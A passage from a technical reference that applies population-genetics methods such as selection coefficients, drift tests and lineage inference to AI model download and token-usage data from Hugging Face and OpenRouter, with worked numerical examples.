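Some old models have huge download counts and almost no users. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small language model. Automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download OPT-125M to check that the software still works. Counting each user once a day doesn't solve this, because the tests run day after day.

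To deal with such cases, Longpre and colleagues use a "rolling window" that counts a download only if it comes within a year of the model's creation. They reason that better or cheaper models usually appear within a year, and that automated downloads come to dominate later. This is sensible for measuring current popularity, but it treats every model as dead after one year, including those that people still use.

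Any lifespan estimated from the filtered data will therefore be a year at most, however long people use the model. The window also excludes a larger share of downloads for models that stay in demand longer. Suppose two models each get 10,000 downloads over their lifetimes, but one's weekly downloads halve every three months and the other's every year. The window includes about 9,400 downloads for the first and 5,000 for the second.

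Shares can jump for the same reason. Suppose three models get 100 downloads a week each. When the oldest turns one year old and drops out of the filtered counts, the other two each go from a third of the total to half. The log-odds of each against all its competitors rises by 0.69, although no user has switched. The log-odds between the two younger models stays at zero, so a selection coefficient for a pair of models is still usable until the older one is a year old. To measure persistence, an analyst has to use the unfiltered counts and remove automated downloads model by model, which requires knowing what software caused them.

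### Who gets the credit for a derived model

A download of a quantized model can be credited to the quantized copy or to the original. Longpre and colleagues consider both choices valid, and in some analyses they credit the base model and its developer. The choice makes a large difference because lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models, received 16.4 percent of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Crediting the originals would shift much of that share to their developers.

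Counting a derivative's downloads only for the derivative shows which files people choose, while also counting them for its base model measures the success of the whole lineage. If a base model has 100 downloads and its derivatives have 900, its own count is 100 and its lineage's count is 1,000. Comparing the lineage's count with a derivative's own count would count some downloads twice, because the lineage's count already includes the derivative's downloads.

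Crediting a model for its descendants' use also requires knowing which models descend from it. Longpre and colleagues paid annotators to trace the origins of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for 49.6 percent of all downloads. The annotators treated a model as derived only if it inherited another model's weights. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's answers would therefore have no parent in these data.

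### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes customers' requests to more than 300 open and closed models from over 70 providers. It has millions of users, and more than half of its usage comes from outside the United States. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes over 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers saw the time, model and token count of each request but not its text, and they took users' locations from billing addresses. The study also tracks how long groups of new users stay with a model, which helps estimate how long an advantage lasts.

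Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter, and the other two, including the lead author, work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. OpenRouter benefits if readers regard its traffic as typical of the market, and the study calls the platform "a representative lens" on large-scale use. The study's limitations section, however, says the data offer only a partial view and leave out enterprise usage, models that people run on their own machines, and closed internal systems.

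Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter as a source but rejected it because its selection of models and its user base are limited, and because its figures overrepresent models that customers can't get through an API (a connection for software) anywhere else. This overrepresentation matters less for selection coefficients than for shares. Suppose two models each process 1,000 billion tokens a week in the whole market, but 5 percent of the first model's traffic goes through OpenRouter and 50 percent of the second's. OpenRouter would record 50 and 500 billion, which gives the first model 9 percent of the pair's tokens when its true share is half. If those percentages stay the same, the log-odds is wrong by the same amount every week, so *s* is still correct. But *s* will be wrong if the percentages change, for example because the first model's customers start buying directly from its developer.

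Token counts improve on download counts because they register each use, cover closed models, and exclude software that loads a model without running it. Their main defect is that they overstate the use of wordy models. OpenRouter counts the tokens a model generates while reasoning as well as those in its answer. If two models get equal numbers of requests and one starts using four times as many tokens per request, its share of tokens rises from 50 to 80 percent without any new users. Counting requests or users avoids this problem.

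Changes in who uses the platform can also look like selection. Asia's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 13 to 31 percent. Suppose a model always handles 40 percent of Asian tokens and 10 percent of everyone else's. Its overall share would rise from 13.9 to 19.3 percent, an increase in log-odds of 0.39, even though nobody switched models. An analyst can check for this by calculating shares separately for each region.

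The two datasets can differ widely. Longpre and colleagues found that Chinese developers' models received 17.1 percent of downloads in the year to August 2025. On OpenRouter, open models from China averaged 13.0 percent of all weekly tokens and other open models 13.7 percent, so Chinese models processed about half of the open-model tokens. The gap arises partly because the download figures include image and speech models and credit repackaged Chinese models to whoever repackaged them. Neither figure measures the overall popularity of Chinese models.

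### What closed developers know

Download data leave out closed models, which probably account for most use. Closed models from outside China averaged 70 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that closed models get 80 percent of usage and 95 percent of revenue.

A developer's direct sales and internal use appear in neither dataset. To estimate the fitness of closed models well, outsiders would need weekly tokens or active users for each model version, including use inside the company. To trace descent, they would need to know which earlier weights each version started from and which other models' outputs it was trained on. Even developers who publish their weights have become less open about training data, which makes it harder to tell which models were distilled from which others. In 2022, 79.3 percent of downloads went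 to models whose training data was disclosed and available, but by 2025 the figure was below 40 percent.

### How many parents are missing

On Hugging Face, uploaders can name a parent in the model card, a page that describes the model. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, looked for cards for more than 800,000 models. About 290,000 had none. The researchers had a language model read the rest, and about 35 percent of those cards contained no useful information about the model's origin. In total, about 470,000 models, just under 60 percent, had no card or an uninformative one, although the paper's introduction says "over 60%".

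The remaining 330,000 cards often named only the original base model, not the direct parent. After reading 500 cards, Horwitz and colleagues estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the parent. So at most about 165,000 models, or a fifth of the total, had a documented parent. The hub has since grown a great deal, but *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, a 2025 position paper by Horwitz, Hoshen and others, still described most public models as undocumented.

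Missing parents distort comparisons mainly when they are more common for some base models than for others. Suppose two base models have the same number of children, but 40 percent of the developers who build on the first name it and only 10 percent of those who build on the second do. The first will seem to have four times as many children. The *Atlas* paper proposes a single graph of the world's models, with their attributes and the weight changes that connect them. Documentation can't fill in most of this graph, so the paper calls for methods that infer a model's ancestry from its weights.

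### Inferring parents from weights

Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer (Model Tree Heritage Recovery), relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little. It has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between the weights of every two models, layer by layer. In a test family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent–child links on the path between two models in the family tree. Siblings, for example, are two links apart.
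2. Sort the models into families, since unrelated models are much further apart than relatives.
3. Work out which of two close relatives came first. Kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a set of numbers contains many extreme values, tends to rise while a model learns general skills and to fall when a developer fine-tunes it for a narrow task. Among fine-tuned models, the parent should therefore have the higher kurtosis.
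4. Find the tree that connects each family with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for every link that points the wrong way according to kurtosis.

The researchers tested MoTHer mainly on sets of 105 image-recognition models they had trained themselves, with five families of three generations in each set. A link counted as correct only if both the pair and the direction were right. Accuracy was 0.94 with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, and 0.96 to 1.00 with LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains a small set of changes to frozen weights. For families that mixed the two, the paper reports 0.90 in its text and 0.83 for the whole set in its results table. Accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.79 in a larger family with five generations. Quantizing half the models lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is encouraging because hubs contain many quantized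 copies.

MoTHer correctly placed all but one of the links among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, mistaking version 1.4 for a child of version 1.3 rather than its sibling. But the researchers first had to specify that these versions had become more general through training, which reverses the kurtosis rule. With the wrong label, the method would have swapped parents and children. In their main tests, the researchers also specified the number of families.

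MoTHer assumes that each model has one parent. In a small experiment with merged models, Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents every time by comparing weights. But an equal average of two base models had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent's descendants and only 0.19 to the other's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Weight similarity can therefore identify a merged model's parents without measuring how much each contributed.

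### Inferring relatedness from outputs

Weight comparisons don't work for closed models or for models with different architectures. In *PhyloLM* (2024), Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri compare outputs instead, using a method from population genetics. They treat a piece of text as a gene and the tokens a model might add next as its variants. Two models are genetically close if they continue many texts with similar probabilities.

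In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of models' whole answers. They give each model 600 prompts from six standard test sets, and a second model turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They join these lists and compress the result into one short list, the model's "DNA". Models that give similar answers have similar DNA, even if their architectures differ.

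Wu and colleagues extracted DNA from 305 language models. They took 83 pairs that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they assumed to be unrelated. They trained a classifier on 80 percent of these pairs and tested it on the rest. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a related pair above an unrelated one, was as high as 0.992. The AUC for *PhyloLM* was 0.788.

These results come from about 33 test pairs at a time, half of them related. Almost all pairs on a hub are unrelated, so false alarms matter much more there. The reported precision of 0.905 and recall of 0.982 imply that the classifier flags roughly 10 percent of unrelated pairs. The 305 models form 46,360 pairs. If the 83 listed pairs were the only related ones, the classifier would wrongly flag about 4,800 pairs at that rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that some apparent errors are real but undocumented relationships.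 That is plausible, but an analyst would still have to check each flagged pair or set a much stricter threshold.

DNA can still narrow down a model's parentage when the record is incomplete. The model cards for Vicuna 7B and Orca 2 13B list Llama as the source but don't specify which version. Vicuna's DNA falls among the Llama base models, while Orca's falls among the versions trained for chat.

DNA does not show which of two models is the parent. Wu and colleagues build a family tree by repeatedly joining close neighbors, then place the root halfway along the longest path. Placing the root there assumes that all branches change at about the same speed, yet they conclude from the tree that Qwen and Gemma models evolve faster than Llama models. DNA distance is also a poor measure of how much training separates two models. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 10 math examples moved its DNA by 0.69,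 and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

Circular reasoning is the biggest danger in estimating inheritance. If we choose as a model's parent whichever candidate behaves most like it, the two will be similar even when nothing passed between them, and heritability estimated from such pairs will be too high. A distilled student may also resemble its teacher without having any of the teacher's weights. For behavioral traits, it's safer to use parents that developers have declared or that we can identify from the weights.

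### Inferring the order of fine-tuning

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) recovers the direction of descent without seeing the weights. Its method, TRACE, needs the probability that a model assigns to a given answer, which some APIs return. Fine-tuning on a task raises the probability of the answers used in training, and later generations inherit part of this increase.

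For each task, TRACE calculates how much the average log-probability of the answers changes from one model to another. A child should exceed its parent on exactly one task, the one its developer has just added, and its grandparent on two. A possible parent's score is the largest increase minus the larger of the second-largest increase and the size of the largest decrease. Suppose a model exceeds one candidate by 0.9 on translation and 0 on math, and another by 0.9 on translation and 0.7 on math. The scores are 0.9 and 0.2, so the first candidate is probably the parent and the second the grandparent. TRACE then picks the tree with the highest total score.

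Ogawa and colleagues built 25 families of seven or nine language models. TRACE-Edge, the main version of their method, identified the right parent for 74 percent of models when it could use the actual training examples, and for 55.8 percent when it had only new examples of the same tasks. Random guessing would get about 17 percent in a seven-model family, and always naming the root as the parent would get about 32 percent overall. On the families built from the largest base model, TRACE-Edge got 23 percent with only new examples, while always naming the root would get 33 percent.

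Even these results depend on favorable conditions. The researchers gave TRACE the identity of the root model and the tasks developers had used, and no model was missing from any family. A simpler method that used the models' weights found every parent–child pair, but not which model in each pair was the parent. Where weights are available, it makes sense to start with them.

Errors in assigning parents distort later estimates. If 26 percent of the assigned parents are wrong and do not resemble the true ones, a heritability of 0.80 will be estimated as about 0.59. The drop would often be smaller in practice, since a wrong parent is likely to be a sibling or grandparent with similar traits.

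### Deleted models and false birthdays

Longpre and colleagues include only models that were still public when they collected their data. A model that attracted many users in 2021 is missing from the 2021 figures if its owner has since deleted it. If owners tend to delete unpopular models, older generations will look more successful than they were, because owners have had more time to delete the unpopular ones.

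Deletions also break lines of descent. Suppose a license changes in 15 percent of parent-to-child steps. If the middle model in a three-generation line has been deleted and an analyst links the grandchild directly to its grandparent, the chance that the license differs is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 percent, assuming that no change is later reversed. The mutation rate will then appear nearly twice as high as it is. Saving a list of public models every week would solve both problems from then on, because each disappearance would have a date.

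Birth dates are also unreliable for older models. Hugging Face began storing creation dates only in March 2022 and gave earlier models a placeholder date from that month. A snapshot therefore shows a false burst of births, and a parent and child that both predate the change appear to be the same age. The placeholder also distorts the one-year window, because a model from 2019 would count as new until March 2023. This may explain why BERT, a language model that Hugging Face has distributed since 2019, is near the top of Longpre and colleagues' all-time ranking despite the window. With BERT's true date, only downloads made in 2020 could have counted. For older models, the first week with any downloads is a better estimate of the birth date, although it can't be earlier than June 2020.

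Re-uploading a model also gives it a false creation date. Stable Diffusion 1.5 dates from 2022, but two copies of it rank among the most downloaded models listed as created between August 2024 and August 2025. An analyst who compares the files can merge such copies and keep the earliest date.

The table sets out which parameters each source can inform once an analyst has dealt with these problems.

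| Source | Unit | Coverage | Main bias | Parameter it can inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads, all ages (Longpre and colleagues) | One download per user per day | 851,000 open models, 2020–2025 | Automated downloads; deleted models missing | Persistence, after removal of automated downloads |
| Hugging Face downloads, first year only (Longpre and colleagues) | Same | Same models up to age one | Every model "dies" at one | *s* between two young models |
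| OpenRouter traffic (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Tokens | Over 300 open and closed models on one platform | Direct customers missing; wordy models gain | *s* between models, including closed ones |
| Model cards (Horwitz and colleagues) | Declared parent | At most a fifth of 800,000 models in 2024 | Some developers document more than others | Number of derived models, heritability, mutation rate |
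| Weight comparison (Horwitz and colleagues) | Inferred parent | Open models with the same architecture | Wrong direction if the type of training is mislabeled | The same three, including heritability of behavior |
| Output comparison (Wu and colleagues) | Relatedness of a pair | Any model that answers prompts | Imitation looks like descent | Membership of a lineage |
| Fine-tuning path (Ogawa and colleagues) | Inferred parent | Models that return probabilities, with known tasks | Errors when models or tasks are missing | Order of descent in small, well-documented families |

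## Estimating a selection coefficient from changing shares

An analyst can calculate a selection coefficient, *s*, from the shares of two models on two dates. It is harder to tell whether the shares changed because users preferred one model, or because of chance, a price cut or a developer moving its customers to a new version.

### The log-odds estimator

Suppose the use of two models grows exponentially from C₁ and C₂ tokens a week, at rates r₁ and r₂. After t weeks, their use is

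N₁ = C₁ × e^(r₁t) and N₂ = C₂ × e^(r₂t)

If p is model 2's share of the pair's tokens, then p/(1 − p) equals N₂/N₁. Taking logarithms gives

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln(C₂/C₁) + (r₂ − r₁) × t

The log-odds therefore follows a straight line with slope *s* = r₂ − r₁. Growth that both models share cancels out, so the slope doesn't depend on whether the whole market is growing or shrinking. With only two dates, the slope is the change in log-odds divided by the time between them. *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series* (Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin, 2013) shows that this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

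If a model's share rises from 10 to 20 percent in eight weeks, its log-odds rise from ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386, an increase of 0.811. Dividing by eight gives an *s* of about 0.10 per week. If the advantage lasted, the model would reach 50 percent about 14 weeks later.

With more than two dates, the usual method is to fit a straight line to the log-odds. *Observation delays can bias inference of selective advantage in evolutionary competition* (Valaška and Boďová, 2026) does this for coronavirus variants in the United Kingdom, using only the days on which the new variant's share was between 5 and 95 percent. Outside that range, small changes in share have large effects on the log-odds. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent increases the log-odds by 0.69, almost as much as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, and on an AI platform a single customer could cause the smaller rise. Few AI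 models reach 5 percent of a whole platform's usage, so it is better to apply such a cutoff to a model's share of the combined usage of the two models being compared.

### Why the unit of time matters

Valaška and Boďová estimate that the Delta variant gained on Alpha at 0.107 per day, while the AI model in the example gained 0.101 per week. Delta's advantage was therefore about seven times larger, and at its rate the rise from 10 to 20 percent would have taken less than eight days. A coefficient of 0.1 is ambiguous without its time unit.

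Biologists often state *s* per generation. Multiplying a weekly coefficient by the length of a generation in weeks gives the coefficient per generation. If a generation of AI models lasts 26 weeks, the example's coefficient is about 2.6 per generation. If it lasts a day, as it might for quantized copies, the coefficient is about 0.014. A value of 2.6 would be extraordinary in biology. Feder and colleagues' program searches only between −2 and 2, and some of their formulas are accurate only when *s* is much smaller than 1. It's safest to calculate in weeks and convert the result at the end, if at all.

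### Many models at once

A market with dozens of models doesn't divide neatly into pairs. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) analyzed 380 trillion tokens of licensed OpenRouter data from January 2024 to April 2026. By a standard index of concentration, tokens were spread across the equivalent of 9 equally popular models at the start of that period and 30 by the end.

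Comparing one model with all the others combined gives misleading results, because the others are a changing mixture. Suppose models A, B and C start with 60, 30 and 10 percent of a market. B's use grows 0.05 per week faster than A's, and C's grows 0.15 per week faster than A's. B's share rises to 32 percent by week 10 and falls to 24 percent by week 20. The growth rates stayed the same throughout, and B's share fell because C, which grows faster than B, had become a large part of the market. An analyst who looked only at B's share might wrongly conclude that B had become worse.

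Multinomial logistic regression avoids this problem by fitting all the shares together. Abousamra, Figgins and Bedford (2024), in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency*, write the share of variant v at time t as

f_v(t) = exp(α_v + δ_v t) / Σ_u exp(α_u + δ_u t)

Here α_v sets the variant's starting share and δ_v is its growth rate. The denominator sums over all variants so that the shares add up to 1. Only differences between growth rates affect the shares, so the analyst sets α and δ to zero for one reference variant. The selection coefficient of one variant relative to another is the difference between their δ values. In the example, B has an *s* of 0.05 per week relative to A and −0.10 per week relative to C.

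The method suited the pandemic because several variants often circulated together and laboratories counted them continuously. *Emergence of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron lineages BA.4 and BA.5 in South Africa* used it on 15,225 virus sequences to compare two new lineages with the other Omicron lineages. *Genomic epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 variants during the first two years*, a study of Colombia, grouped rare variants as "other" and let growth rates change gradually over time, but only where the better fit justified the extra parameters. Both ideas would help with AI models, since most have tiny shares and few keep a constant advantage for long.

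The formula applies to tokens as well as to infections, but some of the assumptions used for infections don't hold for AI usage. The Colombian study converted growth rates into reproduction numbers by assuming an average of 4.7 days between one infection and the next, and AI usage has no equivalent interval. A virus sequence also usually represents one patient, while one customer can generate billions of tokens, so software that treats each token as an independent observation will report margins of error that are far too small.

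The formula also implies that a new entrant takes users from every existing model in proportion to that model's share, leaving the ratio between any two of them unchanged. This is often unrealistic. A new version of Claude probably takes more users from the previous version than from a model that people use for roleplay. If so, the log-odds between the old Claude and the roleplay model will change slope when the new version appears, and treating all versions of Claude as one family will work better.

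### Testing for drift

Shares also wander by chance, so an analyst has to ask whether drift alone could have produced the observed change. The frequency increment test, which Feder and colleagues introduced, divides each change in share by a measure of how far drift tends to move it:

Yᵢ = (νᵢ − νᵢ₋₁) / √[2νᵢ₋₁(1 − νᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)]

In this formula, νᵢ is the share at time tᵢ. Drift moves shares further when they are near 50 percent and when more time passes, and the denominator corrects for both. Under drift alone, the rescaled changes average about zero. The test compares their mean, Ȳ, with its standard error:

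t = Ȳ / √(S²/L)

L is the number of changes and S² is their sample variance. The analyst looks up t in Student's t-distribution with L − 1 degrees of freedom.

Here are two invented models whose shares both rise from 10 to 20 percent in eight weeks.

| Model | Week 0 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10% | 12% | 15% | 17% | 20% |
| Erratic | 10% | 16% | 11% | 19% | 20% |

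The two-date estimate of *s* is 0.10 per week for both models. The steady model's rescaled changes are 0.033, 0.046, 0.028 and 0.040. Their mean is 0.037 and its standard error is 0.004, so t is 9.3 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.003. The erratic model's changes are 0.100, −0.068, 0.128 and 0.013. Their mean is slightly higher, at 0.043, but its standard error is 0.044. That gives a t of 0.97 and a p-value of about 0.40, so drift could easily explain the erratic model's rise.

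The test needs at least three dates, because it takes at least two changes in share to estimate how much the changes vary. With only three dates, t must exceed 12.7 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so three are rarely enough in practice. Feder and colleagues applied the test to viruses that infect bacteria, which other researchers had grown at rising temperatures. In one population, a mutation went from 1 of 10 sampled viruses to 3 of 10 and then 10 of 10, yet the p-value was 0.119. Only one mutation in the experiment gave a significant result, although most were probably beneficial.

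More data help only if the series covers the right period. Noise hides weak selection, while very strong selection can carry the variant to takeover between two observations, so that later ones add nothing. Feder and colleagues estimate the strength a given series can best detect as the value of *s* that would bring the variant close to 100 percent just as the series ends. For a model that starts at 10 percent and a series of 26 weeks, that value is about 0.20 per week, taking 95 percent as the endpoint. An advantage of 0.01 per week would be very hard to detect in that time.

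Statisticians would normally use a likelihood ratio test, which compares how well models with and without selection fit the data. But Feder and colleagues found that the standard version gives too many false positives in short series, sometimes 50 times as many as it should. Their own test is usually accurate or too cautious.

Researchers have already used the test outside biology. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (2018) considers its use on the changing frequencies of words in dated texts, and notes that it relies on selection leaving a different pattern from drift. AI usage can break that assumption because the test treats each change as independent of the previous one. A large company may take two months to move its offices to a new model, so one decision would produce eight weekly increases. A significant result is then much weaker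 evidence than the p-value suggests.

### How many independent choices?

In Feder and colleagues' model, the variance of the rescaled changes under drift is 1/N, where N is the population size. If a generation lasts one week, the erratic AI model's shares fluctuate roughly as much as they would in a population of 130. The relevant population is closer to the number of independent decisions about which AI model to use than to the number of tokens processed, which might be in the billions.

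A few customers may make most of those decisions. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) describes OpenRouter as dominated by a few models and a few apps. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute a spike in tool use in May 2025 mainly to one large account. Apps also tend to switch all at once. Borri and colleagues found that 35.8 percent of the applications on OpenRouter used more than one model in the latest month, and the median application sent all its tokens to one.

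To account for differences in how much customers use, one can square each customer's share of tokens, add the squares and take the reciprocal. Suppose one customer generates half of all tokens and 1,000 others generate 0.05 percent each. The sum is 0.25 + 1,000 × 0.0005² = 0.25025, so the 1,001 customers are equivalent to about four equal ones. If each customer chose at random between two equally good models, each model's share of tokens would have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 equal customers.

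This correction requires account data, which an outsider who sees only total tokens doesn't have. An analyst with that data can also recalculate *s* without the largest customer. If the estimate then falls from 0.10 to 0.01 per week, the original estimate mostly reflected that customer's purchasing decision. The analyst can also draw random samples of whole customers, recalculate *s* for each sample and see how much it varies.

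### Estimates from OpenRouter's shares

Borri and colleagues report the shares of OpenRouter usage that went to closed and open models in the weeks of January 1, 2024 and April 13, 2026, 119 weeks apart. They do not calculate selection coefficients, so the last column is this reference's own calculation.

| Measure | Closed share, 2024 | Closed share, 2026 | Log-odds, 2024 | Log-odds, 2026 | *s* per week |
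|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 9.4% | 54.8% | −2.266 | 0.193 | 0.021 |
| Tokens | 15.6% | 51.6% | −1.688 | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| Dollars | 51.9% | 84.7% | 0.076 | 1.711 | 0.014 |

For tokens, the log-odds rose by 0.064 + 1.688 = 1.752 over 119 weeks, or 0.015 per week. Closed models gained on open ones by all three measures. At the rate for tokens, their odds would double about every 47 weeks.

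However, the sign of *s* changed during the period this average covers. Aubakirova and colleagues found that open models gained share during 2025 and had about a third of tokens by late in the year, which leaves closed models with two-thirds and a log-odds of 0.69. Combining the two studies gives an *s* for closed models of about +0.024 per week up to late November 2025 and −0.031 per week over the next 20 weeks. These values are rough because the one-third figure is approximate and the studies may classify some models differently. Still, a prediction for mid-2026 based on the average of 0.015 would probably have got the direction wrong.

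The coefficients also describe categories whose members kept changing. Almost all the closed models of April 2026 were different from those of January 2024, so the estimates reflect both users' choices and the quality and timing of new releases. The frequency increment test also can't be used with data from only two dates.

Roleplay allows a narrower comparison. Aubakirova and colleagues report that in May 2025 closed models handled about 70 percent of roleplay tokens, open models from outside China 22 percent and Chinese open models 8 percent. By late November, the figures were about 42, 43 and, by subtraction, 15 percent. Taking the interval as 28 weeks, this reference's own calculation gives the non-Chinese open models an *s* over closed models of [ln(43/42) − ln(22/70)]/28, or about 0.042 per week, and the Chinese open models 0.041. Since the two groups gained at nearly the same rate,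 the cause may be a trait open models share, such as lower prices or looser content filters, but identifying it takes other methods (see "Finding out which trait is being selected").

### New entrants, prices and capacity

New models arrive so often that analysts have little time to measure any of them. Borri and colleagues found that, on average, only 58 percent of the ten models with the most tokens were still in the top ten four weeks later, and 35 percent after twelve weeks. For developers, the twelve-week figure was 85 percent. Part of the gap probably arises because developers replace their own models.

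A new model lowers every other model's share at the same time. If the log-odds between pairs of older models stay on their previous trend lines, the older models' relative fitness has not changed. The new model's first weeks are the least reliable data, because its log-odds starts at minus infinity and rises steeply as curious users try it. The estimate of its selection coefficient should therefore begin after the launch surge.

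A price cut usually appears as a step in the log-odds on a known date. Borri and colleagues compared each open model with itself over time and found that a 1 percent lower price was associated with about 1.17 percent more tokens. On that estimate, a 10 percent cut would raise use by 13 percent and the log-odds by 0.12. If the cut came halfway through nine weekly observations, a straight line fitted to all nine would give an *s* of about 0.02 per week, even if the model had no advantage before or after the cut. Fitting separate lines before and after the cut avoids this error.

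It is uncertain how much prices affect usage. Borri and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model on the same day and found no significant effect of price. Across different models, Aubakirova and colleagues found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. That comparison is weak evidence about the effect of price cuts, because expensive models are often better. Giving a model away can have a much bigger effect. xAI's usage was mostly programming until late November 2025, when roleplay and other uses grew noticeably. The change coincided with free distribution of its model through consumer apps, which Aubakirova and colleagues think brought in many non-developers. A sudden change in what people use a model for is a good sign that its growth comes from a promotion rather than a lasting advantage.

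Capacity limits can make a popular model look unfit. If a company has only enough computers to process 100 billion tokens a week, its model's use stops growing there while rivals' use keeps growing, so the model's log-odds falls even though demand exceeds supply. The signs of a capacity limit are a flat token count, slower responses and more failed requests. OpenRouter also lets developers name a fallback model for when their first choice is unavailable, so an outage at one company can make another company's model look fitter.

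### Advantages that depend on share

A model's advantage may grow as it becomes popular, because more people write tutorials and tools for it, or shrink, because the users who benefit most switch first. In either case, the log-odds follows a curve. If *s* is 0.10 per week when a model has 10 percent of the market but falls to zero at 30 percent, the share will level off at 30 percent and the two models will coexist.

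A model's selection coefficient, *s*, can fall because it depends on the model's share or because rivals have improved, and a curve alone can't show which. Comparing several regions on the same dates helps to separate the two explanations. If *s* depends on share, it will be lower where the model is already common, whereas if rivals have improved, it will fall everywhere at about the same time.

Aubakirova and colleagues suggested that open models had reached an equilibrium at roughly 30 percent of tokens. By April 2026, their share was 48.4 percent, according to Borri and colleagues. Either the earlier plateau was temporary or conditions changed enough to move the equilibrium, and an observer could not have predicted which would happen from a few months of flat shares.

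### Different groups of users

Combining groups of users can make an advantage look smaller than it is in each group. Suppose a model's share rises from 10 to 20 percent among programmers and from 80 to 90 percent among an equal number of students, over the same eight weeks. In each group, *s* is 0.10 per week. In the combined data, the share rises from 45 to 55 percent, so *s* is only 0.05. The UK coronavirus data may show the same effect. Valaška and Boďová's estimates for Delta ranged from 0.107 per day in Scotland to 0.122 in Northern Ireland, with England at 0.118, but their estimate for the UK as a whole was 0.107.

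A change in what people use models for can also look like selection, as Asia's growing share of OpenRouter's tokens can. Programming rose from about 11 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than 50 percent by late November. A model that always handled 40 percent of programming tokens and 10 percent of the rest would have gone from 13.3 to 25 percent of the total without anyone switching models. That gives an *s* of 0.017 per week over about 45 weeks, slightly more than the advantage of closed over open models in the table.

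The remedy is to estimate *s* within each group and then combine the estimates. *Global estimates of the fitness advantage of SARS-CoV-2 variant Omicron* (Van Dorp, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) did this for forty countries with a hierarchical model, which estimates an overall advantage while letting it vary by country. For AI, the groups could be regions, tasks or customer sizes.

Arrivals from outside can also look like selection. *Estimating the strength of selection for new SARS-CoV-2 variants* includes a separate parameter for infected travelers, who can make a variant more common in a country even if it spreads no faster there. The equivalent for AI is an app that joins a platform, bringing a million users and a preset model. In account data, almost all of that model's growth would come from new accounts, while existing customers would keep using the same models as before.

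### Reporting delays

Records often lag behind events, and the lag may differ between variants. If each variant grows at a constant rate, the lag doesn't affect the estimate of *s*. For a variant growing at rate r, a delay of d weeks multiplies the recorded count by e^(−rd), which shifts the log-odds line up or down but doesn't change its slope. Valaška and Boďová show that random delays have the same effect, as long as their distribution doesn't change over time.

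The problem arises when growth rates change. With delays of d₁ and d₂, the recorded coefficient at time t is

s_obs(t) = r₂(t − d₂) − r₁(t − d₁)

so the analyst is comparing one variant's growth at one time with the other's growth at another time. Suppose two base models attract derived models at growth rates that both fall by 0.01 each week. Model 1's rate starts at 0.20 per week and model 2's at 0.25, so model 2's true advantage is always 0.05. If developers who build on model 1 take four weeks longer to publish their work, the records show model 1's growth as it was four weeks earlier, when it was 0.04 higher. The estimated *s* is then 0.01. If the delay affects model 2 instead, the estimate is 0.09.

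The recorded log-odds follow a perfectly straight line in both cases, so a good fit doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. Valaška and Boďová found the same problem in simulated epidemics, where variants compete for a shrinking pool of people who can still catch the disease. In one simulation, the estimate was 31 percent too high even though a straight line explained 99.99 percent of the variation in log-odds. In others, the error ranged from −47 to +61 percent, but the fit was worse.

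To see whether delays could matter, an analyst has to plot each model's own growth rate. Delays do little harm if the rates are steady, but if they are changing, the analyst also has to check whether some models' records lag more than others'. Unequal lags should be a minor problem for OpenRouter's token counts, because the platform logs tokens with each request. They are a more serious problem for counts of derived models, because fine-tuning a large model can take much longer than quantizing a small one.

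### When a developer replaces a version

Forced replacement produces the most extreme coefficients. Suppose an old version has 10 percent of a platform's tokens and its successor has 2 percent. The developer retires the old version and redirects its users, so the successor's share jumps to 12 percent within a week. The log-odds of its share rise by 1.9, which gives a selection coefficient of 1.9 per week. Valaška and Boďová estimate a coefficient of about 1.7 per week for Omicron's replacement of Delta, so the successor appears to have spread faster than Omicron, even though the developer moved users to it without their choosing it.

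This failure is easy to recognize when the data list versions separately. The old version drops to almost nothing on an announced date, the same accounts appear under the new name, and the family's total share stays at 12 percent. If the developer keeps the old name, the usage data don't show the change of version.

To measure users' choices, the analyst should combine the versions and calculate *s* for the family. The change in traits between the old and new versions then belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the change from parent to offspring, rather than to selection. But if a quarter of the redirected customers move to a competitor in the following month, that is selection against the new version, and it will appear as a fall in the family's share.

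### Acquisition and retention

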